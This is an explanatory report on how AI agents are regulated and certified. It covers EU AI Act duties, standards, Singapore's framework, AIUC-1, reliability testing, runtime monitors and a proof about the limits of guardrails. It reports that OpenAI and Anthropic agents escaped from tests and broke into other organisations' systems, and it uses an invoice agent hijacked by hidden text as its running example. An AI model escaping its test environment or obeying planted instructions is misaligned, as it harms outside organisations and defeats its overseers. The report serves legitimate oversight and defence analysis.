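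For as long as the system is in use, the provider must collect and analyse data on how it performs. The deployer must monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If it appears to present a risk, the deployer must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. The text doesn't require a runtime monitor, so having a recruiter review a sample of rankings each month might be enough.

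Providers must report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. It would probably be a serious incident if an agent screening candidates systematically rejected women, but probably not if one candidate cheated with hidden white text.

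### Standards that make the duties checkable

An auditor can't easily test whether a log records the "relevant" events. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write them, then publishes references to the finished standards in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows such a standard gets a "presumption of conformity": authorities assume it meets the legal duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't must prove compliance another way.

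A standard could apply the logging duty to agents by requiring them to record the time, the tool, the values sent and the text returned for each tool call. An auditor could then pick a hundred calls from the records of services the agent used, such as a bank or mail server, and count how many appear in the agent's log. The auditor may well work for the provider, because the AI Act lets providers of most Annex III systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves.

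The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards. The draft prEN 18282 covers cybersecurity, and prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Neither was available as a harmonised standard when lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. CEN and CENELEC had changed their procedures in October 2025 to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. If they meet that schedule, providers will have about a year to apply the standards before the postponed duties take effect.

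### Oversight of each action

A standard could still test the wrong thing if it treats human oversight as something a provider sets up once. *Article 14 at runtime* (2026) raises this concern about the AI Act's article on human oversight. It argues that a company can't satisfy the article for an agent by approving the model before release, because the agent does its damage later, through individual actions. The piece is a contributor's post on a Commission discussion platform and does not represent the Commission's view.

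The post's example is an agent that has permission to read, export and delete data. Each permission can be reasonable, and each call might pass a test on its own, but an agent that uses all three in succession may be stealing the data and destroying the original. According to the post, Article 14 therefore requires that every consequential action be allowed, blocked or sent to a person, and that the reason for the decision be recorded.

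The post describes a possible system in which software gives each action a risk score with a range of uncertainty. A score of 0.4 is more certain if the likely range is 0.35 to 0.45 than if it is 0.15 to 0.85. In the second case, the action could be nearly harmless or very dangerous, so the company might send it to a person. The company would keep the decisions in a hash-chained log, where each entry contains a short code computed from the previous entry, so altering an old entry would break the match with the next one. The company would also have to adjust the scores as the agent's tools and users changed.

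In reply, Remy Wehrung argued that a company should first explain why it gave an agent those three permissions together. He also worried that the monitoring software could become another black box, and that checking everything would make agents useless. He pointed out that banks don't review every employee's keystrokes. Another contributor, Henri Sirkkavaara, answered that banks do score every transaction as it happens and send only a small fraction to staff. He added that no outsider can check a company's reasons for granting permissions without seeing how the agent used them.

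Sirkkavaara's comparison better suits an agent that moves money. If the invoice agent makes forty calls to pay ten bills, software could score all forty and flag only the payment to an unfamiliar account for an employee to review. But the company would face Wehrung's question sooner, and might remove a dangerous permission as a result.

The post's reading of the law goes further than the text. Article 14 requires oversight during use, so approving a model once would not be enough. But it leaves the form of oversight open and does not mention a decision for each action. The post's own example also weakens its case for individual decisions, because the danger lay in the sequence of calls. Software that checked each call without tracking the earlier ones would miss it. The post also recommends a product, an open-source tool called Vaara that does this kind of checking.

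In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg propose moving oversight to the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and their work across different systems. This would help with the data theft if one agent read the files and another exported them, because a monitor attached to either agent would cover only one of the two steps.

### Duties on the makers of models

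A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, including the large language models inside most agents. Since August 2, 2025, providers of these models have had to document them and give information to companies that build on them. The July postponement did not affect these duties. A small firm that builds an invoice agent on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic can therefore ask the provider about the model's limits, but the firm remains responsible for its own agent.

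The Act places further duties on providers of the most capable models, which it treats as a systemic risk, meaning that their failures could cause harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses this risk. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, and its published answers on the Act mention autonomy and the use of tools. Providers must run tests that include simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and tampering.

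These duties concern the model more than the agent. They could lead a provider to make its model harder to hijack, but they wouldn't stop an accounts department from giving an agent an unrestricted payment tool.

A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can meet the duties. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Signatories have committed to reassess risks after serious incidents and add safeguards when a risk becomes unacceptable (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators could examine whether the companies keep those commitments. Pandit also suggested cutting off a model's internet access until its provider has fixed a safety problem.

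Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models through its AI Office. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also have a model withdrawn or recalled. Pandit doubts that this would prevent another incident, since a provider could say it had shut down the model and moved to a different one.

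The July amendments also make the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems built by the same company or group that developed the underlying general-purpose model. If OpenAI sold an invoice agent running on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, while a national authority would supervise a start-up selling a rival agent on the same model. National authorities would also supervise the businesses that use either agent.

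The office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers began. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office has enough legal power but needs more resources and political backing.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

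The Commission first used the new powers in August, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. These demands are called requests for information, as was NIST's public notice in January, but anyone could answer or ignore the NIST notice.

It emerged in October that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after their agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office had found the documents both companies volunteered insufficient. Its questions covered outside evaluation, the monitoring of how models are used, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

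On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or slip to January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not formally accused either company of breaking the law.

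The companies may have a defence, because both incidents happened during testing. The Act, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before a company puts them on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests. He thinks it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

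An unnamed Commission official disagreed in remarks to Euronews, reported in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The official accepted that the Commission would not police testing itself, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission has compared such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. It also told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own summary of the Act, which says the law does not cover research and development before release.

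The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that the effect of this exception on an escaped model is unclear. The exception probably doesn't help the Commission much, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and nobody intended these agents to attack outside companies.

The duty to reduce systemic risks gives the Commission a better argument, because it expressly includes risks from a model's development. If a company later sells the model, the AI Office could ask whether it assessed the danger of an escape beforehand. People familiar with the matter similarly told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument would be much weaker for a model that the company never releases, and Scannell's reading fits that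 case better, even if the escaped agent does the same damage.

The invoice company is doing ordinary testing if it tries its agent on doctored invoices and a dummy bank. It can't expect the exemption to cover a month-long trial in which the agent pays real suppliers. Without the exemption, the main duties would still apply only if the agent were high-risk.

### Britain, ETSI and the allied agencies

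The British government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI on January 31, 2025. The code covers AI systems in general, and its 13 principles run from design to disposal. In the principles, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to follow the code, and "should" marks a recommendation.

Unlike the AI Act, the code applies equally to the invoice agent and the recruitment agent. A company following the code would apply least privilege to its agent. It would have to log what the system and its users do so that it could investigate incidents, and it should analyse those logs for unexpected behaviour. The code also recommends building in ways for people to oversee the system, but it doesn't specify which payments a person should approve.

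Britain offered the code to ETSI as the basis for an international standard. ETSI issued a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and followed it with a full European Standard, EN 304 223, which keeps the 13 principles. That standard is also voluntary unless a contract requires it. It is not one of the AI Act's harmonised standards, even though a European standards body issued it, so following it does not give a provider the Act's presumption of conformity.

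In May 2026, cyber security agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published "Careful adoption of agentic AI services", joint guidance specifically on agents. The guidance is not legally binding. The agencies advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks, avoid giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and keep people in control of actions with serious consequences. An accounts department might follow this advice by having an agent prepare payments for a few months while an employee sends them.

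### China's standard for generative AI

China's GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since November 2025, sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. The "T" marks it as a recommended national standard, but Chinese regulators can use such standards when they assess whether a service complies with binding rules. GB/T 45654-2025 deals mainly with the safety of training data, models and generated content. A company could use it to check whether an agent's model produces prohibited text, but would get little help from it in deciding which bank accounts the agent may pay.

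### Singapore's framework and the invoice agent

Singapore gives more detailed guidance on what an agent's operator should do. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on January 22, 2026. The voluntary framework recommends that companies limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, make specific people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and train its users. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to a person or department, much as NIST's identity project does.

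The framework says companies should decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. It suggests high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as payments, and unusual behaviour. Users may also set their own limits, such as allowing purchases below a certain amount. For monitoring, the framework advises companies to concentrate on high-risk activities such as financial transactions, set thresholds for alerts and plan how to respond to them.

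In October 2025, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore separately released a draft addendum on agents to its security guidelines for AI systems. In the addendum, which is also voluntary, the agency recommends mapping the agent's workflow, finding where an attack could enter and choosing controls for each point. For the invoice agent, the map would show text from strangers entering through the email tool and reaching the payment tool unchecked.

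The table compares the AI Act with Singapore's framework. The middle column covers the agent's recruitment work, on the assumption that the agent also ranks job applicants.

| | AI Act: paying invoices | AI Act: ranking applicants | Singapore's framework: paying invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | No high-risk duties | Binding from December 2, 2027 | Voluntary |
| What to log | Nothing specified | Events relevant to risk and monitoring, kept for at least six months | The agent's activity, with priority for payments and other high-risk actions |
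| What to approve | Nothing specified | No particular action, but trained people must be able to override and stop the agent | Payments and other irreversible or unusual actions, with limits the company can set |
| What to do when something goes wrong | Nothing specified | Suspend use if there is a risk, and report serious incidents | Follow the response planned for that type of alert |

A company that followed Singapore's framework would have had a chance to stop the fraudster, because the agent would have paused before sending the money. The AI Act would not have required this pause. Of these documents, Singapore's framework has the most useful instructions for an agent that pays bills, but it is voluntary.

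The company would also have to pause the right payments and show the employee the right information. If it required approval only above $5,000, nobody would see the fraudulent invoice for $4,200 unless the company had also marked a first payment to a new account as unusual. Even then, the supplier's name and the amount would both look correct, so the approval screen would also need to show that the account number differed from the one in the company's records.

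## The case that agents can be certified like other software

A company that buys an invoice agent can't easily check for itself whether the agent pauses before the right payments. The seller may keep the code secret, and few accounts departments employ anyone who knows how to attack a language model. An independent certifier could check the agent once on behalf of every buyer. Certification already works for far more dangerous software, including the software that flies airliners. Many objections to certifying agents assume that a certificate guarantees more than certifiers have ever promised.

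### What certification has meant for software

*Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) treats certification as a decision that the harm a particular system might do in a particular setting is unlikely or minor enough to accept. The certifier needs a claim about which harms matter and how much risk is tolerable, evidence from tests and reviews, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. On this definition, a certificate covers one version of the system in one setting, and some risk remains.

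Aviation authorities approve software as part of an aircraft, usually under the guidelines DO-178B and its successor DO-178C, which sort software into five levels by the consequences of failure. At Level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, developers must trace the code to written requirements and test it thoroughly. Among other things, the tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a payment program pays only when the account is on file and the amount is below a limit, this takes three tests, one where both conditions hold and one where each fails alone.

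Under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, the maker writes a security target, which identifies the exact product version, the threats it should resist, and assumptions about its surroundings. A laboratory evaluates the product against that document, and a national authority issues the certificate. Assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that the evaluators examined more evidence, but not necessarily that the product has stronger defences.

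Neither system guarantees flawless software. Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4 in 2002, on the assumption that its users were well managed and not actively hostile. Microsoft kept fixing security holes in it for years. Rushby describes a Boeing 777 that pitched wildly near Perth in 2005 because its certified software was written on the assumption that at most one accelerometer would be faulty, and two were. He still thinks the traditional methods are effective, since accidents rarely happen in the conditions that designers anticipated.

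A certificate for an agent could record the same things. It would name the model version, the scaffold's code, the standing instructions and the tools, and describe the setting in which the agent may work. The aviation tests would not transfer to the model, though, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. Testing every decision in the code that runs the model would reveal little about which account the agent will choose. To test the model, a certifier would need to run the agent many times and count the failures.

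### Four possible certificates for the invoice agent

People who argue about "certifying agents" often mean different things by it. A certifier could examine the model, the scaffold with its permissions, the organisation that makes the agent, or the complete agent at work in one company.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main standard for organisations. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to control how it develops or uses AI. Accredited certifiers are still scarce in some places. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that an Australian firm had become one of only four certifiers accredited for the standard by the joint Australian and New Zealand body. As with any certificate for an organisation, a buyer would learn about the maker's procedures from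 it, but not how often the invoice agent pays the wrong account.

A certificate for the model would show how a named version did on standard tests, such as how often it followed instructions planted in an email. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports that BSI, Britain's national standards body, introduced a scheme in October for the performance of language models. A certificate covering resistance to planted instructions would help a buyer choose between two agents built on different models. But a model that is harmless in an agent that only drafts replies could lose the buyer money in one with a payment tool.

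The scaffold is ordinary software, so the older methods suit it well. Suppose its payment tool refuses any account that isn't in the supplier records. A tester can confirm this without predicting what the model will do, because the rule applies to whatever the model outputs. This is also part of the case for enforcement layers. After that test, the buyer would know that the agent could not send the $4,200 to the fraudster, provided nobody had tampered with the records. They would still not know whether the agent would pay the same bill twice.

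The most informative certificate would cover the agent as deployed in this department, with its suppliers, permissions and approval limits. It fits Rushby's definition best but is also the most expensive, because the next company will have different settings and need its own assessment. Makers of security products partly solve this problem by certifying a product in a stated configuration and telling customers to keep to it. An agent's certificate could specify that the supplier tool must be read-only, and a company that let the agent edit bank details could no longer rely on the certificate.

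### Certificates already on sale

The best-known scheme written for agents is AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The auditing firm Sensiba says that an accredited auditor reviews the production code, configuration and logs, and the agent is then tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it can receive a certificate. AIUC updates the standard every quarter. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a certificate covers a specific system or product and lasts 12 months, but the maker must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it.

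The scheme requires more than resistance to attacks. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a control for logging the system's actions and outputs, where permitted, so that people can investigate incidents. A good auditor of the invoice agent would presumably ask whether those logs include the text of each invoice. CompliancePoint says a company that already has AI governance in place might finish the whole process in five to ten weeks.

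Nearly everyone describing AIUC-1 has a financial interest in it. Sensiba sells the audits, CompliancePoint is a consultancy, and Fin sells a customer-service agent. BSI sells an audit of operational controls for the same certificate. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, reports in *AIUC-1 Explained* that AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic's Ben Mann. AIUC also arranges insurance for agents. A company that earns a commission on each policy has less reason to test honestly than an insurer that pays for losses.

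AIUC's control over its own scheme is probably a bigger concern than the marketing. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and carries out the technical tests, whereas outside bodies accredit the firms that certify to ISO/IEC 42001. The agent's maker chooses and pays the auditor and decides which agent to submit, and AIUC-1 has no definition of an agent that would limit this choice. The maker could submit its agent with the payment tool switched off, then advertise the certificate to customers who will switch the tool on.

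The scheme has since gained a more established partner, the American accountants' institute (AICPA). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA joined AIUC in October 2026 to offer a combined review of AI systems and agents. The review pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a long-standing type of report in which an accountant examines how a service company protects its customers' data. Accountants already have professional rules on independence, which could help with the problem of makers choosing their auditors, but only if those rules also apply to the people running the technical tests.

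In an accord released on September 29, 2026, the White House called on AI developers to have outside auditors or evaluators assess their safeguards, which has increased demand for this kind of work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An evaluator might also assess controls that it helped to design. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosed conflicts of interest and reports that make their limits clear. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from such rules, but the accord does leave qualifications and independence undefined.

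Certification can also harm people outside the transaction. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review of the responses to NIST's January request, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) warn that a certification regime could become a barrier to entry for small firms. They expect this even from voluntary standards, because courts, insurers and government buyers tend to adopt them as the measure of reasonable care. In *Just-in-Time Certification*, Rushby (2007) called traditional certification "hugely expensive" and a barrier to innovation. A start-up could afford ten weeks of auditing for an invoice agent more easily than aviation's methods, but it would have to pay again for each product.

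### How many trials a reliability claim needs

Certification could also set a maximum failure rate and require a maker to show that its agent doesn't exceed it. Suppose an agent has the same probability *p* of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If it does so, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. An agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial.

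Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The table applies this to the company that pays 20,000 invoices a year.

| Trials with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Reliability shown | Wrong payments a year at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 97% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 99.99% | 2 |
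| 300,000 | 0.001% | 99.999% | 0.2, or one every five years |

To show 99.9% reliability with one failure allowed, the certifier needs about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000. Even a good agent that averages one mistake in 10,000 payments has about a one in four chance of making at least one during a 3,000-trial test. A certifier therefore has to decide how many good agents it is willing to reject to keep out the bad ones.

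These numbers look discouraging given the history of aviation software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

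An invoice agent needs much less than that, and it is easier to test. If paying one dummy invoice takes a minute, 100 copies of the agent can process 300,000 invoices in about 50 hours. Software can check the results, since whoever made each invoice knows the correct account. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time, and an invoice agent is such a system. They excluded these systems because their subject was real-time control.

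Finding 300,000 suitable invoices would be harder than processing them. The company receives that many only every 15 years, and running one invoice 300,000 times would measure only the model's randomness on that invoice. A certifier could pool invoices from many companies or generate artificial ones, but artificial invoices may lack the odd layouts and ambiguous reminders that cause real mistakes. If the artificial invoices come from the same few templates, the trials are not independent, and the true failure rate could be well above the calculated bound.

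Some agents would be almost impossible to test this way. A lawyer might need an hour to judge each result from an agent that negotiates contracts, for example. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all, and so is unlikely to become an explicit objective in standards. Ashmore worries that people who merely follow the standard will then miss chances to reduce risk. A scheme for agents could avoid this by requiring a measured failure rate for tasks that software can easily check, such as paying invoices, and other evidence for other tasks.

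### The Princeton proposal

Of the responses to NIST, Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) makes the most detailed argument for reliability thresholds. It estimates that autonomous agents in critical infrastructure will probably need between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability. By the calculation above, demonstrating this would take between 3,000 and 300,000 clean trials. The response adds that no agent came close to such levels as of March 2026.

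They recommend that an agent reach set thresholds before it moves from a sandbox to real work, much as aircraft systems must meet reliability targets before entering service. The thresholds would depend on the use. An agent that is 90% reliable can be useful if a person checks its work, but may be unacceptable if no one does. The invoice agent moves from the first category to the second when the company removes the approval step, even though its software stays the same.

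The comment's evidence comes from a study of 14 models on more than 500 benchmark runs. The published version, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models on two benchmarks and measured consistency, robustness to small changes, the ability to predict failure, and the harm done when the agent breaks a rule. It found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

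Their measure of consistent outcomes shows why an average success rate can mislead a buyer. For each task, they run the agent several times, find the share of successes *p*, and calculate (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds at a task scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because both are predictable. In the comment's example, an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts would score 0.04. If an agent always failed on invoices in foreign currencies, a company could send those to an employee, but it can't do that when it can't predict which invoices the agent will get wrong.

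Rabanser and colleagues keep harm out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They calculate a separate safety score, which is one minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. A severe violation counts four times as much as a minor one. A certifier could also treat harm separately by refusing to certify any agent that has paid a stranger, however good its other scores.

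The Princeton findings are a limited guide to agents now on sale. According to the comment, the tested models came out between early 2024 and late 2025, and newer ones may be more reliable. The researchers also ran each task only five times. Five runs can expose an inconsistent agent, but even if all five succeed, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate for that task is about 45%. A certifier using this method would need far more trials to support a claim of 99.9% reliability.

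### Inputs chosen by an attacker

All of these figures depend on the assumption that the agent will receive invoices like the ones in the test. Butler and Finelli make the same kind of assumption when they treat the chance of failure on each input as constant. A fraudster violates this assumption by looking for inputs on which the agent fails.

Suppose that one hidden sentence in a million makes the agent pay a stranger. A test with 300,000 randomly chosen sentences would miss it about three times in four, and the certifier would then announce a failure rate below 0.001%. The fraudster instead tries a sentence, sees what the agent does and revises it until one works, and can then send it in an invoice every week. The agent's failure rate on those invoices is close to 100%, even though the certified figure is still correct for ordinary ones. Rabanser and colleagues accordingly exclude adversarial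 attacks from their study.

Security certifiers have long dealt with this problem by describing the attacker. Under Common Criteria, evaluators try to break the product and rate the difficulty of each attack by the time, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge it needs. The certificate then covers resistance to attackers up to a certain strength. For the invoice agent, it might record that three specialists who knew the scaffold's design spent ten days trying to misdirect a payment and failed. A buyer can compare this with the attackers they expect.

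A finding that three specialists failed to break an agent in ten days is weaker evidence than a failure rate, since a fourth might succeed on the eleventh day. The finding also goes out of date as attackers learn new techniques, which makes AIUC-1's quarterly tests more sensible than a single annual one. The number of adversarial prompts matters less than how testers choose them. Thousands of prompts from a fixed list could all fail against an agent whose maker has seen the list. A better test would let testers revise their attacks in response to the agent's defences, and the certificate should specify whether they did.

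### Changes after the assessment

The certified version of Windows 2000 included a particular service pack and one additional fix. A customer who installed the next security patch was safer but no longer had the certified version. Agents have this problem more often, because model makers release updates frequently and each may change how an agent behaves. Researchers at Princeton University found that newer models were not always more reliable, and they recommend re-evaluating agents at regular intervals.

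Under Common Criteria, the maker can analyse the effect of a change and keep the certificate if the change is minor. A major change needs a new evaluation. Correcting a spelling mistake in the approval screen would be minor, but replacing the model probably would not be, even if the scaffold stayed the same.

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The invoice agent isn't high-risk, but the version that ranks job applicants would be. If its provider made an unplanned switch to a model that was easier to hijack, that version would probably need a new assessment.

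The Act is more lenient about planned changes. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. It is less clear whether a provider could plan for a model that doesn't exist yet. Writing "we will use the newest model" should not be enough, since nobody could have assessed the result.

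The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more developed version of this idea. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, a company might use a plan to retrain its scan-reading software with images from additional types of scanner.

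A plan for the invoice agent could permit updates from the same model maker. After each update, the seller would test the agent on 3,000 fresh invoices and subject it to adaptive attacks for a fixed number of days. The seller would keep the old model if the new one sent any payment to a wrong account. Adding a tool or raising the payment limit would need the certifier's approval. Repeating the invoice test would cost little, since the seller has already built it. The attacks would cost more because they need skilled people.

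The FDA's approach works best when the manufacturer can describe the change precisely. Retraining on more scans is a narrower change than replacing one language model with another, because the new model may differ from the old one in ways that neither set of tests covers. The plan would also depend on the seller being able to keep the old model. If the agent uses a model hosted by another company, that company may withdraw the model, as happened to customers of Anthropic's two most advanced models in June.

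### Rushby's runtime certification

Rushby proposed certifying systems that can change or meet unforeseen conditions by moving part of the certifier's work to runtime. Rushby would keep testing before release and move only the part of the certification argument that a monitor can check.

The proposal starts with an assurance case, a document that explicitly sets out the claims, evidence and argument. Rushby contrasts this with standards that prescribe a process and leave the reasoning implicit. Under DO-178B, for example, developers show that software matches its requirements, which does not by itself show that the software is safe. Prescribed processes work well where technology changes slowly, but less well for new kinds of systems.

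In the strictest version, the case is a logical proof of the form A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R, which means that if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, system S meets requirement R. For the invoice agent, R might be that money goes only to genuine suppliers. The assumptions might include that the supplier records are accurate, that the payment tool accepts only accounts in those records, and that nobody has replaced the scaffold since the assessment. A monitor can check the scaffold's version before every payment. If the scaffold has changed, the certificate no longer supports the claim that the agent meets R, and the company learns this immediately instead of at the next annual audit.

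Some assumptions are difficult to check while the system runs. Software could not reliably have detected the faulty accelerometers on the Boeing 777, and the invoice agent's supplier records can likewise be wrong without looking wrong. Rushby therefore adds two other kinds of monitoring. One compares the system's behaviour with its behaviour during testing. If the invoice agent always looked up the supplier before paying in tests, and later paid without doing so, the monitor would raise an alarm. The change could indicate an attack or just a situation that the testers missed, so Rushby suggests that logging it may sometimes be the best response.

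The other kind checks safety directly by watching for things that must never happen. A monitor can detect a payment to an unlisted account when the agent requests it, but it can't detect that the agent will never pay a certain bill, because the payment could still come later. Rushby's solution is to add a deadline. In 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 stopped because a computer fault prevented fuel from reaching their tanks. A monitor could have checked a rule that the pumps must run at least once an hour. The accounts department could likewise require the agent to pay or query every invoice within five days.

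The monitor's response can also cause harm. On an American Airlines flight in 1997, the display system treated a roll of more than 40 degrees a second as impossible and reset itself, so the pilots lost their instruments while trying to recover from a real roll. Rushby therefore wants designers to consider the whole system when choosing responses. The invoice agent is a much easier case than an aircraft because it can usually stop safely. If the monitor holds a genuine payment by mistake, the supplier gets its money a day late.

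## The case that no single certificate can cover an agent

Rushby's monitors check assumptions that somebody wrote down before deployment. For an invoice agent, the most important assumption is that no text will make the model disobey its instructions, and nobody knows how to express that in a form software can check. Attackers also keep finding text that does this, and the agent itself keeps changing. People who doubt that one certificate can cover an agent cite these two facts, and since 2026 they have also been able to cite a mathematical proof.

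### Vassilev's proof

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (IEEE Security & Privacy, May 2026) that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, meaning an input written to get past them. In June, NIST announced that his proof supports replacing a "one and done" approach to security with continuous monitoring and updating.

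The preprint Vassilev (2025) starts with a policy that sorts prompts into acceptable and unacceptable. Vassilev treats every guardrail that enforces the policy as a checker, C, which takes a statement T and a proposed proof p. C(T, p) = 1 only if T is true and p proves it. Vassilev assumes that everything an AI system does is computation on strings of characters, that the number of rules is finite and, initially, that prompts can be any length. The proof has four steps.

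1. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts. If there were a longest one, an attacker could add a harmless sentence to it and get a longer one.
2. Choose a large number n. For a prompt x, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so T is true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
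3. Write a program that searches through the unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T. The only part of this program that varies is the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write (20 bits if n is a million). For a large enough n, the whole program is therefore shorter than n bits.
4. If the program ever stopped, it would have output x despite being shorter than n bits, and the checker would have accepted a proof of something false. The program therefore never stops. T is true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts, but the checker can't confirm it for any of them.

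This is Gödel's incompleteness theorem in a form that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. Adding those statements as rules still leaves other true statements that cannot be proved. Vassilev concludes that guardrails have the same limitation, so some adversarial prompt will always get past them. A further theorem extends the result to real models, which accept prompts only up to a fixed length.

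### What the proof leaves open

The move from the fourth step to the conclusion is doubtful. The checker can't confirm a statement about the length of computer programs, but a guardrail can block a prompt without confirming that statement. The preprint also defines unacceptable prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so on a literal reading the x in the proof never reaches the model. And a filter that rejects every prompt is a finite guardrail that no attack can get past. To rule out such a filter, the proof would have to require that guardrails let useful prompts through, which it doesn't.

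Rice's theorem, from 1953, supports a more modest conclusion. It implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would do some particular thing. Suppose suppliers could attach programs to their invoices, and the company wanted to block any that would delete files. Every filter would either block some harmless programs or let some harmful ones through. But the company could choose which mistake to make, and a cautious company would block every attached program.

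Even if an adversarial prompt always exists, an attacker still has to find it. Some string of characters will open any password-protected bank account, but banks still use passwords because guessing a good one takes too long. Vassilev's proof gives no estimate of how common adversarial prompts are or how hard they are to find, and Vassilev acknowledges that it doesn't show attackers how to find one.

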